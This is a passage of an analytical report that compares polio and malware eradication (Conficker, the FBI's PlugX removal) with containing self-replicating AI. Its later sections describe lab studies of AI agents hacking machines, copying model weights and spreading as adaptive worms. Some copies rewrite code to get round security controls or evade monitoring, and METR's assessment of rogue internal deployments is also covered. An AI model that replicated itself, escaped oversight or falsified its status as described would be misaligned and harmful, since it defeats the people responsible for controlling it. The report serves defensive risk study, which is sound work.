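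A long final phase is expensive. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's board approved a budget of US$786 million for 2026, according to its minutes, *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). That is about eight times all the international aid for smallpox eradication between 1967 and 1979. After adjusting for inflation, one year of work on polio still costs roughly as much as all of that aid.

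Some communities also resist the campaign. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for 'fresh thinking' and 'country ownership'* reports independent monitors' concern that people see eradication as a Western goal. Hostility has led to boycotts, and attackers have killed vaccinators and police officers, especially in Pakistan. Because polio seldom paralyses, parents in a village with widespread infection may never have seen the paralysis that vaccinators want to prevent.

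### When the vaccine starts an outbreak

Much of the polio that now paralyses children comes from the oral vaccine. It contains live poliovirus, weakened so that it very rarely causes paralysis. The virus multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there, and the child sheds it for several weeks. Other children can catch it and become immune too. This was one of the vaccine's attractions, along with its low price and the ease of giving a few drops by mouth.

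The Associated Press (2026) explains that the weakened virus in the vaccine mutates as it spreads and can regain the ability to cause outbreaks. It soon runs out of people to infect in a well-vaccinated community, but where many children have missed their doses, it can spread among them for a year or more, long enough to accumulate the necessary mutations. Health workers call the result circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus, and it can paralyse children just as wild virus does.

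The same vaccine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another because immunity levels differ. Suppose one child who sheds the weakened virus would infect two others if nobody were immune. Where 70 percent of people are immune, each infection causes 0.6 new ones on average, and the virus dies out. Where 30 percent are immune, each infection causes 1.4 new ones, and the outbreak grows. The places at greatest risk from the vaccine virus are therefore those where the vaccination campaign has already done badly. Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* also reports that the outbreaks occur in areas with low vaccination coverage.

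Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Wild type 2 had disappeared by 1999, but the type 2 part of the oral vaccine still caused most of the vaccine-derived outbreaks. Keeping that part seemed to do more harm than good. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within about two weeks to an oral vaccine that contained only types 1 and 3. Many also gave children an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot spread or regain strength. This vaccine protects the recipient well against paralysis but is less effective at stopping infection in the gut.

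The plan depended on type 2 virus dying out before too many children grew up without gut immunity to it, but the virus did not die out. Some vaccine-derived viruses were already spreading unnoticed at the time of the switch, and the number of unprotected children grew as more were born. Health workers used an emergency stock of oral type 2 vaccine to stop outbreaks, but the vaccine started new ones where their campaigns missed too many children. Type 2 vaccine-derived viruses caused more than 1,000 cases of paralysis in 2020.

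The outbreaks have since shrunk but not ended. WHO counts 448 type 2 cases in 2024, 228 in 2025 and 80 in 2026 up to 11 August. Vaccine-derived viruses of all three types caused 246 cases in 2025, nearly five times as many as wild virus. Nigeria had 66 of the type 2 cases in 2025, although it has had no wild polio since 2016. Sewage samples from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia have also contained the type 2 virus since the start of 2025, although none of those countries has had a case of paralysis from it.

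Recent reports may overstate progress against polio in Africa. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports the drop in detections and the vaccination of 142 million children in 17 countries. However, WHO's August figures show 102 vaccine-derived cases in its African region so far in 2026, against 91 at the same point in 2025. Reports of sudden limpness in the region fell by 19 percent over the same period. Vaccination may well have reduced the spread, but weaker surveillance would also produce fewer detections.

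Scientists have redesigned the type 2 vaccine virus so that it is less likely to regain strength. Malawi gave children the new version in early 2026, after finding vaccine-derived virus there. The new version is still a live virus, and in 2023 laboratories traced a few cases of paralysis in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to it. Countries therefore still have to vaccinate enough children to keep the virus from circulating.

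Oral polio vaccine is the closest biological precedent for a countermeasure that copies itself and then causes the harm it was meant to prevent. But it was also mainly responsible for reducing polio paralysis from an estimated 350,000 cases a year, when the global campaign began in 1988, to a few hundred. Vaccinators could decide only who received it first, because the vaccine virus spreads from person to person, which the virus in smallpox vaccine seldom did. A self-spreading program released against a rogue AI would have the same drawback, though ordinary software, unlike the vaccine virus, does not mutate as it copies, and a careful designer could give the program an expiry date.

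The polio initiative intends to stop using all oral vaccine once wild virus is gone, because the vaccine would otherwise keep starting outbreaks. The experience of 2016 shows how difficult this will be, since viruses already descended from the vaccine will keep spreading after a country stops using it, wherever enough children lack immunity.

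## Conficker, the worm whose authors fought back

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, had human authors who followed the defenders' work and rewrote the program in response. Mosquitoes and polioviruses had evaded the campaigns against them through chance mutations. The contest over Conficker lasted about five months, and people were still cleaning up infected machines years later.

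The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. It is based on interviews with 15 members of the coalition that fought the worm, so its judgments of how well the coalition did are largely the members' own, although several of them insisted that the study not play down the failures.

### A flaw that already had a patch

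On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a Windows computer over a network, without its user doing anything. Conficker appeared four weeks later, on 21 November, so defenders already had an easy and lasting way to block its original way in. But the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Many owners seldom updated their machines, and people with counterfeit copies of Windows often avoided updates altogether.

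The worm spread within hours. The research institute SRI International was monitoring attempts to break into a set of internet addresses. For most of 20 November it saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour, barely more than the usual background from older malicious programs. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and had reached 115,000 by 9 a.m. the next day. Even if all 3,000 had carried Conficker, the number would have doubled about every three hours. By late December SRI estimated the total at between 1 and 1.5 million computers.

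Owners often didn't notice the infection because the worm used little of a computer's power or network capacity. An infected machine could keep infecting others, much as a person with COVID-19 can before developing symptoms.

### Defenders register the names first

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that run commands sent by whoever controls the malicious program. The operators of earlier botnets had usually sent commands from a few dozen fixed internet names, which defenders learned to block. Each computer infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 random-looking names every day and tried to contact all of them. Conficker's authors could calculate the same list and needed to register only one name on it to reach the whole network.

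Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they could register the next day's names first. The security company FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford to continue. Conficker's opponents were heading for the same problem. *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), by Piscitello of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, reports that by January 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money.

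On 3 February researchers met in Atlanta with ICANN, law enforcement officers and several registries, the organisations that manage name endings such as .com and .org. The registries agreed to block the worm's names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese registry agreed to block names ending in .cn. On 12 February the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, announced itself, and Microsoft offered US$250,000 for information leading to the authors' arrest and conviction. By that day the group had registered every name the worm would try over the next ten days.

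The group pointed these domain names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded each infected computer that contacted them. This blocked the worm authors' orders and gave defenders a daily count of infections. India's smallpox programme had needed tens of thousands of searchers to collect comparable information.

### The authors respond

Conficker's authors had begun adapting before the group existed. The first version fetched a file it needed from a public website, and researchers cut off access to the file. Version B, released on 29 December, carried its own copy. It could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and it disabled popular antivirus programs. One of its encryption components used a method that researchers had published only in October.

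On 16 February, four days after the group's announcement, researchers identified another version, which could receive updates without visiting any of the listed names. Version C followed later that month. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 names a day instead of 250, spread over about 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. It also let infected computers find one another and pass updates directly.

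The defenders had less than three weeks to bring in registries from more than 100 countries. ICANN had never attempted an emergency effort on that scale. Some registries would not block domain names without a court order, and Piscitello notes that even a day's delay could undermine the defence because the worm's lists of names changed daily. A few said their national laws forbade blocking. The great majority eventually cooperated. Meanwhile, the group's main mailing list had grown to at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

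The defence also required near-perfect accuracy. In March the group mistakenly left a few names unregistered, and the authors used them to upgrade more machines to version C. Nearly a million computers received the upgrade in all.

If defenders missed one name in every 10,000, they would miss about one every 40 days with a list of 250 names a day, and five every day with a list of 50,000. Each computer running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so about 1 percent of the computers would try any one missed name. But if they chose their names at random, more than three-quarters would try at least one missed name within a month. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because the worm's authors could lengthen the list far more easily than the defenders could secure it.

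The blocks held on 1 April, and the disaster many newspapers had expected did not happen. About a week later the authors used the direct links between infected computers to send out version E. It installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten owners into paying, and it was set to delete itself on 3 May. Some members of the group came to think the 50,000 names had been a diversion to keep them busy while the authors relied on the direct links.

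### How far the defence succeeded

The authors released no further versions. Most infected computers had versions A or B, and, apart from the slips in March, the group kept the authors from reaching them. All but one of the members The Rendon Group interviewed called this at least a qualified success.

It is harder to say what the group prevented, because nobody established what the authors wanted the botnet for. They may have planned a major attack, or only meant to rent the machines to other criminals, as they seem to have done with version E. The publicity may have scared them off. According to the study, the worm's authors did not seem to have tried very hard, and several members of the group thought a determined opponent would have found and exploited another error. The case is good evidence that a human coalition can keep up with adaptive opponents for a few months, but weaker evidence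 that it can keep up with opponents who persist.

The effort also drew people away from other threats. One member said Zeus, a program criminals used for theft, had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

Blocking the names did not stop the worm from copying itself, either. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 computers a day, some of them for a second time. The group mainly cut infected machines off from the worm's authors, who made all the decisions. That would achieve much less against a self-replicating AI, because each copy could decide for itself what to do next.

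### Six years of clean-up

A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B remained on between 5 and 13 million computers. Members of the group described their attempts to clean infected machines in terms such as "absolute failure", and one thought the group should never have taken on the task.

The sinkholes kept recording, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed their records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The worm's creators had abandoned it early in that period and every relevant patch was already available, so the later decline in infections mainly reflected how quickly people cleaned or replaced their computers.

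A sinkhole records infected computers by their internet addresses. In Germany a home computer's address typically changed every day, while a Dutch customer might keep the same one for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than the Netherlands. Asghari and colleagues instead counted the different addresses seen in an average hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. For each country they then fitted a curve in which infections grew, peaked and fell at a constant percentage rate.

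Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft released the patch. They then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, about 23 percent in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. At the median rate, the number of infected computers halves every year and a half, so a million would take about 30 years to fall to one. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although nobody was directing the worm any more.

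Several governments and industry groups had set up national schemes to speed up this work. The schemes collected data on infected computers, had internet providers warn the owners, and offered help through websites and sometimes call centres. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all had one by late 2011, and Finland had run a similar system since 2005.

Asghari and colleagues found that the schemes had no visible effect on how fast the worm grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. A statistical test of the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the schemes had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time. The test included only a handful of countries with schemes, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The German centre also opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response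 to Conficker.

Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed the Conficker records on to internet providers. The providers may have done little with them, because a botnet cut off from its operators looked harmless. Asghari and colleagues consider this a mistake, because an old infection was a sign that a computer was open to new ones. They compared the records with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses may have inflated that figure, but a stricter day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent.

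Wider conditions in each country mattered more than the schemes. Software piracy rates and general digital development together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. In many countries Conficker also disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

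Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their computers but soon caught the worm again. The owner of an infected computer usually saw nothing wrong, and the main danger was to other people, whereas a smallpox patient's family could see the illness and had good reason to want protection.

### What the defenders were not allowed to do

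The Working Group used sinkholes to locate millions of infected computers, but it had no authority to repair them because they belonged to other people. Registries could block domain names because they managed the list of names.

Rodney Joffe, an executive at the registry company Neustar who later led the group, complained about this in a Canadian newspaper in October 2009. He argued that a law against running programs on a computer without the owner's permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing "the equivalent of vaccines". But the law had a sensible purpose, and a faulty repair could do serious harm. Conficker had infected computers connected to hospital equipment, where an unexpected change might have affected patients.

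Defenders faced technical obstacles as well as legal ones. In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) considered using the worm's own update system to deliver a cleaning program. Version B accepted updates from other infected computers, so a defender could in principle have posed as one. But Conficker installed a file only if it carried its authors' digital signature, a code that nobody else could feasibly forge. Other technical routes may have existed. The original paper also described exploitable weaknesses in the worm, but the Working Group asked Leder and Werner to leave that part out of the public version.

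They did publish tools for owners and network managers. One program detected infected computers over the network, and another removed the worm. A third worked as a kind of vaccine by imitating the marker Conficker used to check whether a copy was already running. Each tool worked only if someone chose to use it. A counter-worm, like the Welchia worm released in 2003, would have broken into the computers without anyone's consent.

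### Removal with a judge's approval

American investigators have since found a legal way to clean other people's computers. When someone has unlawfully damaged computers in five or more court districts, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a single judge to authorise remote searches of all of them. The malicious program counts as evidence that agents may seize, so deleting it is part of the seizure.

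The FBI used this rule several times before applying it to PlugX. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, Newman (2021) requested a warrant covering computers infected with a program called Emotet, with strict limits on what agents could copy or alter. In April that year the Justice Department (2021) asked a court in Texas to let the FBI uninstall "web shells", which intruders had planted on email servers to control them remotely. According to the Justice Department, another operation in January 2024 neutralised a botnet of hundreds of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence controlled.

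PlugX is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers and stealing their files. Around 2020, hackers produced a version that spreads as a worm by copying itself on to USB drives. The FBI believes the Chinese government pays these hackers. Infected computers took commands from a single IP address written into the program, and the hackers lost control of that address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how two researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired it for seven dollars in September 2023. Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted their server, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

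Unlike Conficker, PlugX did not check for a signature, so whoever held the address could send it commands. One of its built-in commands made it delete itself, so a single reply from the server could clean a computer, but any infected USB drive would stay infected and could bring the worm back. Aimé and Meslay designed a more thorough method that would also clean a drive if it was plugged in. They considered this method very intrusive because it ran new code on the computer and moved or deleted files on the drive.

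Sekoia did not send either on its own authority. The Record reports that the researchers worried about the legal problems of a mass clean-up and thought it was a matter for law enforcement. They offered to let each country decide what to do about computers on its territory, which they called "sovereign disinfection".

The United States accepted the simpler method, which an FBI agent describes in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. French police by then had access to the server that infected computers contacted. When a computer connected, the server requested its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent the delete command. PlugX then erased its files and the settings that started it automatically, stopped running and removed itself.

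The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. The ninth warrant was to last 14 days and did not allow agents to collect the contents of anyone's files. The FBI promised to notify owners through their internet providers and to publish a notice, but asked to delay this until 11 January 2025 so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the program.

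A court issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that month that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It is unclear what share of the American infections this was. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses in that time, as the Conficker records showed.

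Other countries moved more cautiously. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks and 22 expressed interest in cleaning them, but only ten went ahead. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address. Several infected computers may have shared an address, or USB drives may have reinfected already-cleaned computers. Either way, the campaign reached far fewer addresses than had been contacting the server on an ordinary day.

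The PlugX operation was a success for bounded tools approved by humans. The command did one job, the FBI had tested it, and people decided where to use it. They did not have to approve each deletion, because one warrant covered every American computer that called in during a fixed period. The approach could work quickly on a large scale once a judge had approved it.

It also depended on unusually favourable conditions. Investigators knew exactly how the program worked, controlled the only address it took commands from and could use a built-in removal command. Conficker's authors had already denied defenders the last two advantages by using direct links and signed updates, and a rogue AI trying to survive would have reason to do the same. The PlugX hackers could also no longer reply through that server, so delay did little to help them. The first American warrant came eleven months after Sekoia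 bought the address, whereas Conficker had infected at least a million computers in about five weeks.

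## Self-replicating AI in laboratory tests

Conficker and PlugX could use only the methods their programmers had given them. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether an AI system can work out for itself how to break into a computer, set up a working copy of itself there and leave it to do the same. By October 2026 several models had done this in laboratories, against machines with planted weaknesses and little or no active defence.

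### From separate skills to a complete copy

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks and gave them to five leading models. The models succeeded at many parts and were improving quickly, but Black and colleagues concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. AISI thought the consequences of a model being able to self-replicate could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and might be especially hard to reverse.

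A model can be fairly good at each stage of self-replication and still usually fail to replicate. If it completes each of four stages half the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four in about 6 percent of attempts (0.5^4). If it completes each stage 95 percent of the time, it completes all four in about 81 percent. The ability to replicate can therefore seem to appear suddenly even when each skill has improved steadily.

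In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research group, published a test of the whole sequence. An AI agent had to find a flaw in a web application on another computer, use it to get login details, and start a working model there. It also had to copy over its instructions and its harness, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. Palisade used four kinds of flaw, and success varied widely between models.

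| Model carrying out the attack | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 6–19% |

The best success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. As the example above shows with the same two figures, this need not mean that any single skill improved thirteenfold.

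The 81 percent is a success rate for copying a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them copy Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is presumably a worse hacker than the models that copied it. A chain that began with Claude would continue at Qwen's success rate, which was at most 33 percent in these tests. Only the two Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one did better.

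Each successful hop from one machine to the next took about 50 minutes, according to the website Live in the Future. The new copy could then attack another machine without further help.

Palisade made the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Live in the Future notes that every target had a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large models, and ran a flawed application that a competent administrator would have patched. The agents also had explicit orders to replicate, and no person reviewed their commands. Watkins, an outside expert, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the ability was no longer purely theoretical. The same article cites researchers who argued in 2025 that self-replication alone does not make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, goals and network access matter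 far more.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

Palisade's agents faced a small number of prepared flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested their program on a whole network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers commonly use. The worm started on one machine, with no information about the others, and ran for seven days without human help. Guan and colleagues repeated this 15 times.

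The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. Evaluators had dismissed models of that size as too weak for the job, because such models lose track of long tasks and repeat methods that have already failed. Guan and colleagues compensated with a more elaborate harness, which split each attack into phases and repeatedly prompted the model to make a plan, compare it with earlier failures, take one action and judge whether it was making progress. After several failures in a row, the harness made the model try another theory of how the target might be vulnerable.

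On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4, or about 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

The worm gained full control in only 44 percent of its attempts. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the model had chosen a sensible method but written faulty code. Other copies could then try the same machine, but the worm still failed to take over about ten machines during the whole week. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 94 percent of the time. This suggests that some machines were much harder to take over than others, and that repetition could not fully make up for the model's weaknesses.

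Guan and colleagues also added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, and supplied published information about the flaws while the worm was running. The worm did not discover the flaws itself, but it used this information to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, one document with public instructions was enough for it to produce a working attack.

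Several features of the experiment favoured the worm. The network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with many secure ones, so a worm would spend more time searching for targets. In the main runs, all copies of the worm also shared a pool of GPUs, which probably made them faster than a worm that had to find its own. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up a new copy of the model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent).

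Guan and colleagues also limited the worm by giving it no tools for hiding, and its traffic had regular patterns that a monitoring system could recognise. They warn that a later worm could use the same reasoning to avoid detection. Even without such tools, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round security controls on the machines. The researchers had placed the controls that confined it on the underlying physical computers, where it could not reach them. They also probed each machine from outside instead of trusting the worm's own logs. Defenders would need to do the same, since a captured machine could falsely report that it was clean.

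### Why one patch is not enough

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. A machine with the patch was immune to that attack, much as a vaccinated person was immune to smallpox, so the worm could not keep spreading once enough owners had patched their machines.

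Guan and colleagues' worm can look for another way in. Suppose a computer has five separate weaknesses, and the worm has a 30 percent chance of exploiting each one. Its chance of getting in by at least one route is

1 − 0.7^5,

or about 83 percent. If the owner fixes one weakness, the chance falls only to 76 percent. Even after the owner has fixed four of them, it is still 30 percent. For a conventional worm that depended on the first weakness, the same single repair would have cut the chance to zero.

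Some of these weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured servers, are the owner's mistakes, and a software company cannot fix them with an update. The worm did about as well against these general weaknesses as against specific published flaws, gaining full control in 55 percent and 52 percent of attempts respectively, with each machine weighted equally.

The difference from older worms is large but not absolute, since Conficker also gained more than one way to infect computers. But its programmers had to write each method in advance, so defenders could study the program and list them all, which is impossible with a program that invents methods as it goes.

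Guan and colleagues did not patch any machines during the runs, so they base their argument on the variety of attacks that succeeded rather than on a direct test. Patching is still useful, since an owner who fixed all five weaknesses in the example would be safe until a new one appeared. They recommend using AI to find and repair weaknesses before a worm arrives, which is work for a bounded service. They also recommend dividing networks so that one captured machine can reach only a few others, which helps even against an attack that nobody has seen before.

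### Copying to cheap devices

The worm in those tests still needed powerful GPUs somewhere on the network. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which they asked whether it could manage without such GPUs. They concluded that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on connected household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

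Their evidence came from several separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, Zhou and Freeman divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the whole model.

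The combined boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target. If an attack took 300 queries and each answer was 500 tokens long, the boxes would need about four and a half days just to generate the answers. This is roughly consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of infected devices would double within days.

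The main replication test used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, all imitating Android devices. The experimenters put a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

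Small models did better at the set-up task when earlier copies had left them notes. Their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Set-up is only one part of replication, but the improvement shows that copies can pass on what they learn without any change to the model's weights.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that Zhou and Freeman had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, they explicitly told the programs to spread, and they deliberately left the target machines accessible without a password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo.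 The business professor Ethan Mollick saw the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged most of this. They said that the open access made their success rate an upper bound, and that their forecast of a small model matching GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 was a rough estimate. They also disclosed that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

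Kurtzer is right that the eight-device test provides almost no evidence about breaking in. The tests by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues do provide some, but they relied on far more powerful computers. None of these experiments had a small model break into cheap devices, run entirely on them and spread from there. It is also fair to object that researchers told the models to spread. They did so in all of these experiments, which therefore measured ability and provide little evidence about whether a model would try to spread without such an order. This matters less for containment, because a criminal could give the same order and the copies would be just as hard to remove.

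Saxton ran a much simpler test in October 2026, using a 1-billion-parameter model on the inexpensive home computer that controls the lights. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight checks. In one failure, it gave a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. Saxton was not testing replication, but the result illustrates the difficulty for a worm on cheap hardware. The model that fitted the device was quick but unreliable, and a larger version that might have done better did not fit.

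### The findings in epidemic terms

Successive rounds of smallpox cases are two weeks apart. If a self-replicating AI took 50 minutes per hop and no hop failed, a response team that took two weeks to arrive would be about 400 generations late.

That comparison sets an upper limit. If every copy also went on making others, the number would double every 50 minutes and pass a million within 17 hours, so the worm would run out of suitable machines well before two weeks. Failed attempts would also slow it down. If only one attempt in three succeeds and a failure takes as long as a success, the worm makes about 130 hops instead of 400. Guan and colleagues' worm, which had to explore a network and choose its own methods, was slower still. It took about five days to reach half the machines, and its longest chains averaged one generation every 33 hours, or about ten in two weeks. The number of captured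 machines rose in roughly a straight line at first and then levelled off, instead of growing exponentially like an unchecked epidemic, possibly because the network was so small.

A smallpox patient recovers or dies within weeks and stops spreading the virus, but an infected computer can keep spreading a worm until somebody removes it. R therefore depends on how long copies survive. If each copy sets up a new one every b days on average, and responders remove copies after L days on average, each copy produces L/b new ones, and the outbreak shrinks when L is smaller than b. If nobody removes any copies and vulnerable machines are plentiful, b equals the doubling time divided by 0.69.

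| Estimate of spread | Time within which responders must remove the average copy |
|---|---:|
| 50-minute attempts, all successful | 50 minutes |
| 50-minute attempts, one in three successful | 2.5 hours |
| Doubling every 3 hours, as Conficker may have done on its first night | about 4 hours |
| Doubling every 3 days, one reading of Zhou and Freeman's forecast | about 4 days |

Four days would give people time to examine a case and approve a response, if they could find the copies. With only two and a half hours, they would need to have approved the response in advance, as judges did for PlugX. A worm on cheap devices could therefore be easier for human teams to pursue than one on powerful machines. It would take about two months to grow from one device to a million if it doubled every three days, while Conficker passed a million in five weeks.

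Whoever removes a copy also has to fix the weakness it entered through. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can recapture a cleaned machine. Deleting a program leaves the computer as vulnerable as before, whereas people who recovered from smallpox were immune.

The host range, meaning the variety of machines that a worm can infect, was wide in the 33-machine network. But only five of the 33 represented machines with GPUs, and copies on the others had to query a model running on another machine. If defenders disconnected every machine that ran the model, the remaining copies could no longer plan new attacks. Defenders would have to find them all, because the worm redirected its queries when one machine became unavailable. Fifteen of the television boxes together ran one model, so disconnecting a few might also stop that model until the worm replaced them.

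If small models become good enough to run the whole process on one cheap device, defenders will lose that opening. Zhou and Freeman note that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. Defenders against Conficker could block the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, but this kind of replicator would leave them nothing comparable to block.

The AIs in these tests adapted much faster than malaria, in which resistance took many generations to spread. Guan and colleagues' worm changed its method during a single attack, and its copies shared any passwords they found, so a discovery on one machine could immediately help an attack on another. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment had a similar effect across generations. These results are laboratory evidence for Bengio's point that AI copies, unlike germs, could pool what they learn. The worm's adaptability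 was limited because it relied partly on a library of techniques that people had prepared, and its model did not improve during the week.

The most persistent problem is the reservoir of publicly available weights. A worm built on an open-weight model can carry the weights with it or, as Zhou and Freeman point out, download them again from a public site. Qwen, GLM and the model on the television boxes can all be downloaded this way. Removing every active copy of the worm would leave the weights on the public site and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. Few people had a reason to object when the WHO asked laboratories to give up their smallpox samples, but open-weight models have many lawful users, so a request to delete them would get much less support.

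However, the weights do not spread on their own. A person or a surviving program has to combine them with a harness and start the result on a vulnerable machine. Guan and colleagues withheld their worm's code and important parts of its design for this reason. Controlling harnesses could reduce new outbreaks, but the protection would not last if other people can build harnesses or models learn to.

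Defenders may also be able to detect the download of the weights. Saxton's compressed model was 768 megabytes, and a model with 26 billion parameters would be about 20 gigabytes at the same compression. A transfer of that size to a smart oven would be suspicious, though on a television box it might look like several hours of high-definition video. A public site could monitor downloads for unusual patterns, but copies could still pass the file directly to one another.

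The laboratory tests do not show how often new outbreaks would start from this reservoir, or how many machines outside the laboratory are vulnerable enough to sustain them. Any estimate of R for the real internet is therefore very uncertain.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

None of the experiments included defenders who noticed the copies and responded. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took security and monitoring into account, but it assessed a different danger. It considered whether the agents AI companies use for their own work might start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

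Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR used this and its own tests to assess whether the agents had the means to act harmfully, any tendency to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. The replication experiments had largely set aside the question of motive by ordering the models to spread.

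METR concluded that AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

That is somewhat reassuring, but mainly about copies inside the companies. A company controls its own computers, keeps records of what runs on them and can disconnect them without asking anyone. Defenders facing an open-weight worm on millions of privately owned devices would have none of these advantages. METR also disclosed weaknesses in the pilot. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and it could remove such information from the report. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

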